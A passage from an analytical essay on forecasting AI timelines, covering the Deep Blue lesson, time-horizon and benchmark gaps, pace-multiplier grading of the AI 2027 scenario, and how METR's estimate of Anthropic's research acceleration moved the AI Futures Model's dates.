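In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and he imagined one that was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

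IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996 and beat him in a six-game match in May 1997. By then it could examine about 200 million positions a second, using chips that IBM had designed for chess. It could only play chess. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

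Deep Blue's victory came almost 30 years later than Simon and Newell had forecast, but before AI had the general intelligence that Hofstadter had thought it would need to win. Neither surprise was a good guide to when general AI would arrive, because Deep Blue won mainly through fast search and expert tuning for chess.

People could dismiss every AI success by deciding afterwards that the milestone was a poor indicator, so such judgments deserve suspicion. But Hofstadter had good evidence for his judgment about chess. IBM had explained how Deep Blue worked, and Go programs still lost to good amateurs in 1997. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and its positions are harder to score, so one would expect this result if the advance in chess came from methods that suited chess.

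Some people then overcorrected. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who followed Go, told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Deep Blue's methods had been a poor guide to Go, but it was also a mistake to assume that nobody would find better ones.

### Tasks an AI can check for itself

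Software is a modern example of the problem. In spring 2026, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AIs' 50% time horizons were about 20 times as long on certain software tasks as on METR's suite. He had expected them to be about four times as long. An AI could check these tasks easily and cheaply, and they needed few new ideas. One example was writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated the horizon on them at between a month and several years.

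Greenblatt attributed the gap to how AIs do this work. An AI first writes a set of tests, then keeps changing its program until the program passes. Mistakes seldom matter because the tests expose them. Easy checking also helps during training, since a company can automatically reward correct answers. He thought checking work while doing it mattered more than checking answers in training.

He tried the approach on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on them, though the code was poor. On an AI research task where improvement was difficult, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

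This could have been a reason to revise forecasts only for easily checked software, but Greenblatt also raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had several reasons:

- The tasks seemed hard, so doing them suggested that AIs, and the training methods behind them, were generally more capable than he had thought.
- Horizons on these tasks appeared to be growing superexponentially, and earlier than his median forecast. He took this as evidence that the same could happen elsewhere.
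- Faster programming would speed up parts of AI research, such as writing efficient code for experiments.
- Better software for organising the AIs' work had improved results, which suggested that people were not yet getting the most from existing models.

New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also exceeded his expectations on other measures, so the revision did not depend on these tasks alone. His third reason adds a direct causal link missing from the worked example, where the milestone did not help anyone reach the target. An early capability that is useful for AI research can bring the target forward even if nothing else has progressed faster than expected.

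Greenblatt revised his timelines only moderately because most AI research isn't like his software tasks. Experiments can be expensive, and people need good judgement to choose and interpret them. He thought AIs' judgement was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Tasks inside AI companies are harder for AIs than METR's tasks. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks were shorter by a factor of two or three. The writer Ramez Naam found a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their time horizons on METR's scale, then compared these with the lengths of tasks that AIs completed inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal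 one and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those figures come from matching models. When Naam used the best benchmark-based horizon as of 1 September 2026, 26.7 hours, the gaps grew to 133-fold at OpenAI and 177-fold at Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The matched comparison is fairer because this one also includes differences between models. The 26.7 hours is also probably too long. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50% success. An AI's 80% horizon is usually much shorter. Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

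The internal side of the comparison also depends heavily on the success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often AIs finished research tasks without human help. The last two rows below are approximate because they come from a METR-style curve fitted to the first two.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
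|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks that take people 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data imply rapid progress at a 50% success rate and very little at 80%. Naam used 80% when he argued that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing far more slowly than benchmarks suggested. If benchmark horizons are about four times as long at 50% as at 80%, then at 50% the benchmark-based horizon would be roughly 12 to 16 times as long as the internal one, instead of 33 times.

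The 80% horizon is short partly because success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's AIs succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. Some tasks may also be impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be about 33 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap.

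Differences in how people estimate human working time could explain more of Naam's gap. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the project. When it first published its time horizons in 2025, it reported that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, much of the gap may come from comparing a newcomer's hours with an insider's. Uncertainty in METR's human times matters less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

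The standard of success differs too. OpenAI counted a task as a success only if it needed no human intervention, so a single correction made it a failure. METR scores most work automatically, and found that AIs did substantially worse when people judged the quality of the whole result. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated. The internal figures understate progress if the researchers gave the AIs harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to choose suitable tasks.

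Even after these corrections, benchmark horizons probably overstate how long a task an AI can do reliably at work. The effect on a timeline depends on whether the gap between benchmark and internal horizons is growing. If both double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap puts internal horizons about 20 months behind the benchmark, and a 12-fold gap puts them about 14 months behind. A forecaster can allow for a constant gap by setting a higher threshold for the target. If internal horizons double only every 19 months, the delay will keep growing, and the benchmark's trend will be a poor basis for the forecast.

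### Patel's missing ingredient

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in June 2025 that impressive models still could not improve with practice, as most jobs require (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use AI to edit transcripts, find good clips and help write essays. The models were reasonably good at first but did not get better, whereas his human editors learned what he and his audience liked. He compared using the models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

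On this view, good results on reasoning tests are strong evidence about reasoning but weak evidence about when AI can replace employees. Patel thought AI would replace fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs if its abilities stopped improving. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including asking people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role.

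An AI 2027 author replied that continual learning might be solved much sooner, with even odds by the end of 2028, because AIs that could do the coding would speed up the research. Greenblatt thought existing training methods already resembled human learning but needed far more examples. He also pointed out that AIs were failing at software tasks that took people only three hours. Tasks that short gave AIs little opportunity to learn on the job, and other weaknesses mattered more.

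In December 2025 Patel kept to his main argument. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. He expected AI companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026, but thought it could take another five to ten years for models to learn on the job as well as humans do. He also defended setting a higher standard for general intelligence, because AIs had passed many of the old tests without being able to do most jobs.

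Later progress bears more on Patel's first forecast than his second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computers, and showed the model filling in an American tax return. Patel's test also requires gathering the documents, as part of what might be a week's work. Neither result shows whether an AI would be better at the job after six months. METR's time horizons can't show that either, because they compare AIs with people who are new to the project.

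### Looking for a second indicator

A forecaster can choose between the explanations by checking another measure whose likely result depends on which one is true. Suppose the benchmark in the worked example arrives in month 8, and the forecaster then checks how well AIs do on messy tasks, which have unclear instructions or no simple way to score the result. The chance that those results are also ahead of plan is 80% if all progress is faster, and 20% under either of the other two explanations.

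| Results on messy tasks | Probability of faster general progress | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | 14% | Month 46 |
| Ahead of plan | 40% | Month 42 |
| Not ahead of plan | 4% | Month 47 |

Another coding benchmark would be much less useful, because easy checking or targeted training could raise both scores. Late in 2026, AIs did poorly on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had asked AIs to design new evaluations and that its researchers found none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that judgement lags behind coding, but a forecaster would need repeated measurements to know whether it was improving more slowly than predicted.

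Measuring uplift is a more direct test of whether AI is speeding up the research that leads to the target. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had taken over some parts of it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but acknowledged that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best AI agents for three months. This suggests that the agents are valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going.

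Training on a benchmark can raise a model's score more easily than its revenue, since customers have to find the product worth paying for. In his December essay, Patel argued that if AIs could do the work of human professionals, AI companies would be earning a large share of the tens of trillions of dollars those professionals are paid. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers reorganise their work. It could be low because useful AI is spreading slowly, or high because of one profitable use, such as coding.

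### When an early result should move only its own domain

A forecaster should revise the forecasts for only one domain if three conditions hold, as they did for Deep Blue. A cause specific to that domain must be large enough to explain the whole surprise, indicators in other domains must still be on schedule, and the new capability must do little to help people build the target.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument about Anthropic's Mythos model in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He accepted that it was much better at coding than its predecessors, but thought its methods probably worked best in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. He saw no evidence that it was an important step towards superintelligence.

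AI ability differs greatly between domains. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because AIs had trouble interpreting what was on the screen. But it also found similar exponential trends across domains. A domain can be far behind coding and still be improving quickly, so a low level of ability alone doesn't meet the second condition.

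Coding does not meet the third condition, because programming is a large part of AI research. A surprise in coding should therefore change a forecast for automated AI research, though by less than the forecast for coding itself. Mathematics is closer to the chess case. AI has proved results that forecasters expected to take decades longer, but proving theorems is a much smaller part of AI research than programming. A forecaster who sees no unexpected progress elsewhere could reasonably move the remaining mathematical milestones much earlier but the date of an Automated Coder only slightly.

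## Scoring progress against a written scenario

A forecaster who follows benchmarks, revenue, uplift and computing power will usually find some ahead of expectations and others behind. The AI Futures Project combines these measures by comparing them all with its scenario, AI 2027. In this method, the forecaster writes a detailed scenario of the future they expect, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario and speeds up or slows down the rest of it to match.

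The first step, writing the scenario, takes the most work. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They included figures that readers could later check, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and the computing power used in training.

### From one metric to a pace multiplier

A pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A value of 1 means progress is on pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The forecaster can compare the actual rise in a quantity with the predicted rise if the quantity should grow linearly, or compare the rises in its logarithm if it should grow exponentially.

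Linear quantity: pace multiplier = (actual − start) / (predicted − start)

Exponential quantity: pace multiplier = log(actual / start) / log(predicted / start)

One of the scenario's worst predictions was for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix bugs in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of 0.19.

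Time horizons need the exponential version of the formula. Suppose a scenario predicts that they will grow from 15 minutes to four hours in a year, which is four doublings, but they only reach two hours, which is three doublings. The multiplier is 3/4, or 0.75. The linear formula would give 0.47, because the last doubling makes up more than half of the predicted increase in minutes.

If the scenario gives a date for the level actually reached, the forecaster can compare dates without assuming any curve. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out and $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached that value in June 2025. The increase took about six months in reality and two or three in the scenario, and Lifland put the multiplier for valuation at 0.44.

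The choice of scores and time period can change a multiplier a great deal. In the online discussion *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader recalculated the SWE-bench figure using scores from AIs that could make several attempts at each problem in parallel. Those scores had risen by 12 points in six months, compared with a predicted 15 in five, so the multiplier was about 0.67. But over the most recent four months they had risen by only 1.8 points, which gives a multiplier of 0.15. The forecaster needs to choose the scores and the period before looking at the results.

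### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It reached this figure by averaging across categories of prediction, and different ways of doing so gave 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The averages across individual predictions were higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have averaged about 53%, given the overall mean of 75%. The group preferred to average by category because it was most uncertain about what capabilities a given amount of computing power would produce, and it could track those capabilities directly.

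The multiplier for time horizons depended on which version of the forecast the group used. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, which reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. The 80% horizon that AI 2027 implied for the end of 2026 also varied, from about three working weeks under the group's old model to about a year under a trajectory the group constructed with its new model.

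To rescale the rest of the scenario, the forecaster divides the remaining times by the multiplier.

New date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace multiplier

AI 2027 depicts a takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. The scenario came out in early April 2025 (2025.25), so the takeoff begins 1.75 years after publication and ends 2.75 years after. Dividing both by the pace of 0.65 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, as the group reported. This is the proportional-slip rule, since dividing by the pace is the same as multiplying by the ratio of actual to planned time.

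The group adjusted those dates because it expected growth in companies' computing power and workforces to slow. It set its simulation model so that the takeoff would match the rescaled dates if growth did not slow, then put the slowdown back in. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Its start was still earlier than both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for full coding automation at the time.

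The authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates, so a multiplier below 1 isn't necessarily a reason for them to push their forecasts later. Lifland's original median for the superhuman coder was 2030. If that means mid-2030, it implies an average pace of only about 37% of the scenario's, though he may have expected most of the shortfall to come after 2025.

### The August 2026 regrading

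By August 2026 the estimate had risen. Lifland and colleagues put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics they included and how they averaged them. They calculated that if it continued at 75%, an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.58, or about August 2027

The calculation starts from the scenario's publication and assumes that AC arrives in the scenario at the beginning of 2027. But the scenario's own milestone was the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027, and using that date would give a result of November 2027. The table applies the group's formula to other paces of progress.

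| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Automated Coder (scenario: start of 2027) | Superintelligence (scenario: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

Kokotajlo gave this method little weight in his own forecast. He mostly followed the simulation model and moved his date for AC one month earlier to reflect the 75% estimate. He was encouraged that the rescaled scenario roughly agreed with three other ways of predicting AC, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the four forecasts were independent, but Kokotajlo helped choose both the scenario's dates and the other methods' parameters.

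### One pace for every metric

The formula uses a single pace, but the metrics gave very different ones. The time-horizon multiplier of 1.04 would put AC in December 2026, the valuation multiplier of 0.44 would put it in March 2029, and the SWE-bench multiplier of 0.19 would put it in 2034. Averaging them is sensible if the differences are mostly noise, but if they reflect lasting differences between kinds of progress, the forecaster needs to know which kind AC depends on.

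Averaging paces also gives earlier dates than averaging delays. Suppose one metric is on pace and another is moving at half the predicted speed. Their average pace is 0.75, which stretches the remaining time by a factor of 1.33. Averaging the delays instead means averaging a factor of 1 with a factor of 2, which gives 1.5. For AC, the difference is three and a half months. Averaging paces makes more sense if the metrics are noisy measurements of one underlying speed, while averaging delays makes more sense if the forecaster doesn't know which metric is the right one.

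### Whether the pace will continue

A multiplier measured since publication also responds slowly to recent changes. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 scenario months. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note with a preliminary estimate of about 75%, or 11.3 scenario months over 15 months. If the two estimates are comparable, the first half of 2026 covered 5.4 scenario months, a pace of 90%.

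At that point, 9.75 months of the scenario remained before AC. At the average pace of 75%, they would take 13 months, and AC would arrive in August 2027. At the more recent pace of 90%, it would arrive in late May. At the scenario's own pace, which the fixed-slip rule assumes for the remaining months, it would arrive in late April. These dates are less than four months apart because more than half of the scenario's path to AC was already over.

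The rules' results differ much more when the forecaster applies them early. In October 2025, a reader in *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that AIs had nearly reached the scenario's August benchmark scores in late September. The reader counted this as five months after publication instead of four, or 25% longer than predicted. If the same ratio held, the "really crazy stuff" due in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 26 months and arrive in June, five months late.

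Late September was almost six months after publication. If the scores were due by the end of August, progress took 1.2 times as long as planned, and the later delay would be about four months. If they were due at the beginning of August, progress took 1.5 times as long, and the delay would be more than ten months. No one in the discussion settled which date "August" meant.

The same reader wondered whether it was right to assume a constant ratio. If progress accelerates only once AI reaches certain capabilities, small early delays might compound, or the world might miss a window entirely. The reader doubted that this would matter much, because AI 2027 projected no large speed-up of research in 2025 and only a fairly modest speed-up of 1.5 times in early 2026.

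A threshold does not by itself make the rescaling wrong. Suppose AI starts to speed up research once it reaches a certain capability level. If everything, including that speed-up, runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, the threshold and everything after it are delayed in the same proportion. Delays compound when something else follows fixed dates regardless of AI progress. For example, investors might fund rapid growth in computing power only until 2028, whatever AI can do by then. A company that was due to reach the threshold in 2027 but gets there in 2029 would have to continue with slower growth in computing power. The group's February adjustment for slower growth in computing power and labour was a correction of this kind.

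### The dispute over uplift

In spring 2026 a critic argued that the 65% figure was too generous. The most important part of AI 2027 is AI speeding up its own development, and the critic wrote that the authors' own estimate put this speedup at only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in practice, had pulled the average up.

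Lifland replied that 17% was a pace multiplier, not a comparison of levels. The authors had calculated it from their original estimate of April 2025 uplift, which they had since lowered. Kokotajlo added that uplift had risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose forecasters estimate uplift at 1.13 in April 2025 and predict 1.25 by the end of the year. They later revise the April estimate to 1.03 and estimate December's uplift at 1.15. By the revised estimates, uplift rose by 0.12, as predicted. But measured from the original April estimate, it rose by only 0.02, or 17% of the predicted amount.

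The two interpretations give very different dates for AC. A true pace of 17% would push it from the beginning of 2027 to 2035. In the example, though, uplift in December 2025 is at the level the scenario predicted for a month and a half after publication, so it is seven and a half months behind. If uplift then rises as predicted, it will stay that far behind, and the fixed-slip rule puts AC in August 2027. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that low uplift was a real sense in which the world was behind schedule, but said that a pace was not a natural way to describe it.

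Kokotajlo also disputed the claim that the average mostly reflected measures that had little to do with practical use. Leading AI companies' revenue had by then exceeded the scenario's prediction, and he thought revenue was closely related to what AI can do in the real world. The critic agreed that revenue deserved a lot of attention. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year, while extraordinary for such a young technology, still seemed very low for AIs as capable as the benchmarks implied.

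The critic was right that the metric closest to the target should count for more than the others. But uplift was also the metric the authors could measure least well, and they relied mostly on educated guesses. By November, Lifland and colleagues had inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this metric had looked further behind than any other, and much of the change came from better evidence about what was happening inside one company.

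### Changing the metrics between gradings

Some of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% may have come from changes in what the group counted. For the August grading, Lifland and colleagues removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 computing figures. They also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company because they lacked data. Finally, they split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AIs.

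It made sense to drop expired predictions, because a score from mid-2025 is weak evidence of progress a year later. But one of those dropped was SWE-bench, which had a multiplier of 0.19. If a category contained metrics at 0.19, 0.8 and 1, dropping the first would raise the average from 0.66 to 0.9 without any change in actual progress. Dropping computing predictions that were on schedule could lower the average. The group could have separated the effect of changing the metrics from real changes in progress by publishing the February average recalculated with the August metrics.

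Benchmarks can also change while a prediction is pending. AI 2027 predicted a score of 65% on the original OSWorld test by mid-2025, but OSWorld's developers then released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, readers compared the two and found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 28% on the original and about 36% on the replacement, while OpenAI's Operator had fallen from 38% to 31%. With shifts that large in both directions, nobody could reliably convert the predicted score to the new version. An AI system scored 70% on OSWorld-Verified in early October, but whether it had reached the scenario's milestone was a matter of judgement.

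The group's largest error in August was on public awareness of AI, because its chosen survey question showed no increase. Lifland and colleagues suspected they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A reader of the update trusted the survey more than the group's impressions, which probably came from people unusually interested in AI. Others pointed out that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI advances. One member of the group accepted that the category perhaps should have been left out of the estimate, and added that this would have shortened the resulting timelines.

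That is a good argument for excluding public awareness, but the authors made it after learning which way the exclusion would move the result. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing metrics and weights when writing the scenario, and by keeping predictions about society separate from those about the speed of AI progress.

### Events that have no pace

Many of the scenario's predictions are about events that either happen or don't. In the third step of the method, the forecaster checks whether the world is "veering off in a different direction entirely" and should rescale the scenario only if it isn't. In February the group judged that most of these yes-or-no predictions were on pace. For example, AIs that could act as personal assistants had appeared but struggled to attract widespread use, as AI 2027 described. One exception was the race between American companies, where the leader was at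 most two months ahead of its rivals instead of the predicted three to nine.

The section of AI 2027 on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power. In August the AI Futures Project said it would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario's leading company was also secure against criminal gangs and insiders by then, but the group thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had achieved this. Other details were closer. For example, the scenario put Chinese AI about six months behind, and an analysis the group cited found a gap of about seven months.

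None of these misses changed the pace multiplier. Some were not yet misses by this method, since at 75% of the scenario's pace, events from mid-2026 should happen around December. But a government's decision to consolidate an industry doesn't depend on technical progress the way a benchmark score does, so there is little reason to expect it to be late by the same proportion. The decision also matters less for AC than for what happens afterwards. In a forecast of international competition, the same miss would be a reason to rewrite the scenario instead of stretching its timeline.

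Events can also happen in a different order than the scenario predicted, which a single multiplier can't capture because it only delays or advances them all. In a later comment on *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader who had been tracking 53 of the scenario's claims wrote that concerns about security and government involvement were becoming concrete before some of the capabilities that were supposed to cause them.

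## Conditioning a simulation model on a surprise

A single pace multiplier moves every event in a scenario by the same proportion. In a simulation, computing power, coding and research can each run ahead of or behind schedule, and a forecaster can calculate what a surprise in one implies for the others. The AI Futures Project has used a simulation called the AI Futures Model since December 2025. In November 2026, the project had to decide how to handle an observation that was very unlikely under the model.

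### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company trains with four times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. The AI Futures Project converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by assuming every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

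Each simulated run repeats a loop. AIs at the current level of effective compute automate some of the coding, and the model combines their work with that of human programmers. How fast training methods improve depends on this coding labour, the computing power available for experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Better methods raise effective compute, so the next AIs automate more of the work. Since August 2026 the model has also simulated training runs, so a better method has no effect until a company trains an AI with it. This change slowed the simulated takeoff somewhat.

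Many quantities in the loop are unknown, such as how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows, so each forecaster supplies a probability distribution for every uncertain parameter. The computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the loop and records when the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrive. It repeats this many times with new draws. The model's probability that AC arrives by a given date is the proportion of runs in which AC has arrived by then.

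The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. In August, runs with Brendan Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland set his own forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes in it. He was glad he had done the same in 2025, when his model put the superhuman coder in December 2028 and he gave 2030 as his median.

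### New data, new parameters and a new structure

A model's dates can change when forecasters add new measurements, choose different parameter values, or rebuild the model. The April 2026 revision involved both new data and new parameter values. The AI Futures Project switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

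Partly because of these data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a new opinion about the requirement for an AC, which can't be determined by measuring the time horizons of current AIs.

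A simplified calculation shows how much the doubling time and the required horizon matter. Suppose AIs have an 80% horizon of one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each or 50 months at 4 months each. With the 4-month doubling time, lowering the requirement to one year removes another 6 months. The full model also includes automation and the possibility that successive doublings get faster. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved by about a year and a half.

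Changing a model's structure can shift its forecast even more, without any new evidence. When the AI Futures Project replaced its old model in December 2025, its forecast for AC moved about three to five years later. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed how the model estimates the level of effective compute that AC requires. They had relied on time horizons, but nobody knew which horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did. They added two alternatives, uplift and revenue. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed AI gives programmers, grows exponentially.

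Months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. These put AC 5 × log₂(19), or 21, months away, in May 2028. With a present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's study, AC would arrive a year later. With the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from their surveys, AC would arrive in May 2027.

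For revenue, the leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group extended that relationship to the revenue it thought a company would have on reaching AC. Each forecaster then weighted the three methods. The group tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, to avoid unconsciously steering the results towards its existing views. Lifland's one exception was that he saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

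### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

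METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices, such as different ways of estimating task difficulty, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

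When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from the public models alone, but he thought the unreleased internal models ruled this out.

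Deciding how much of the speed-up came from AI was harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when progress sped up in late 2025. One researcher said he now tried more of the ideas that used to take a day or two just to code and run.

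Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers move faster. The benchmark trend is public, but the 80% guess depends much more on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Some of what surprised forecasters in November had probably already happened by the summer. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had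 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From METR's estimate to a 1.7-fold acceleration

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used the assessment to revise their forecasts. Progress was running at 1.9 times its old pace. They got their 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration roughly by attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI and adding the resulting 0.72 to 1. The table applies the same 80% to METR's other figures.

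| METR's figure | Pace relative to the past | Pace from AI alone, if AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Range across other analyses | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3–3 | 1.2–2.6 |

According to 凤凰网, when the group set its model to imitate the trends in AI 2027, the simulated acceleration reached 1.7 only around April 2027. Even Kokotajlo, in his August forecast, had put the chance of reaching 1.7 by November at less than 4%. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, noting that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in a document published about six weeks earlier.

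### Discarding the runs that do not match

To find out what an estimated 1.7-fold acceleration implied for later milestones, the group selected the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by that amount in November 2026 and looked at when those runs reached SAR. It left the parameter distributions unchanged.

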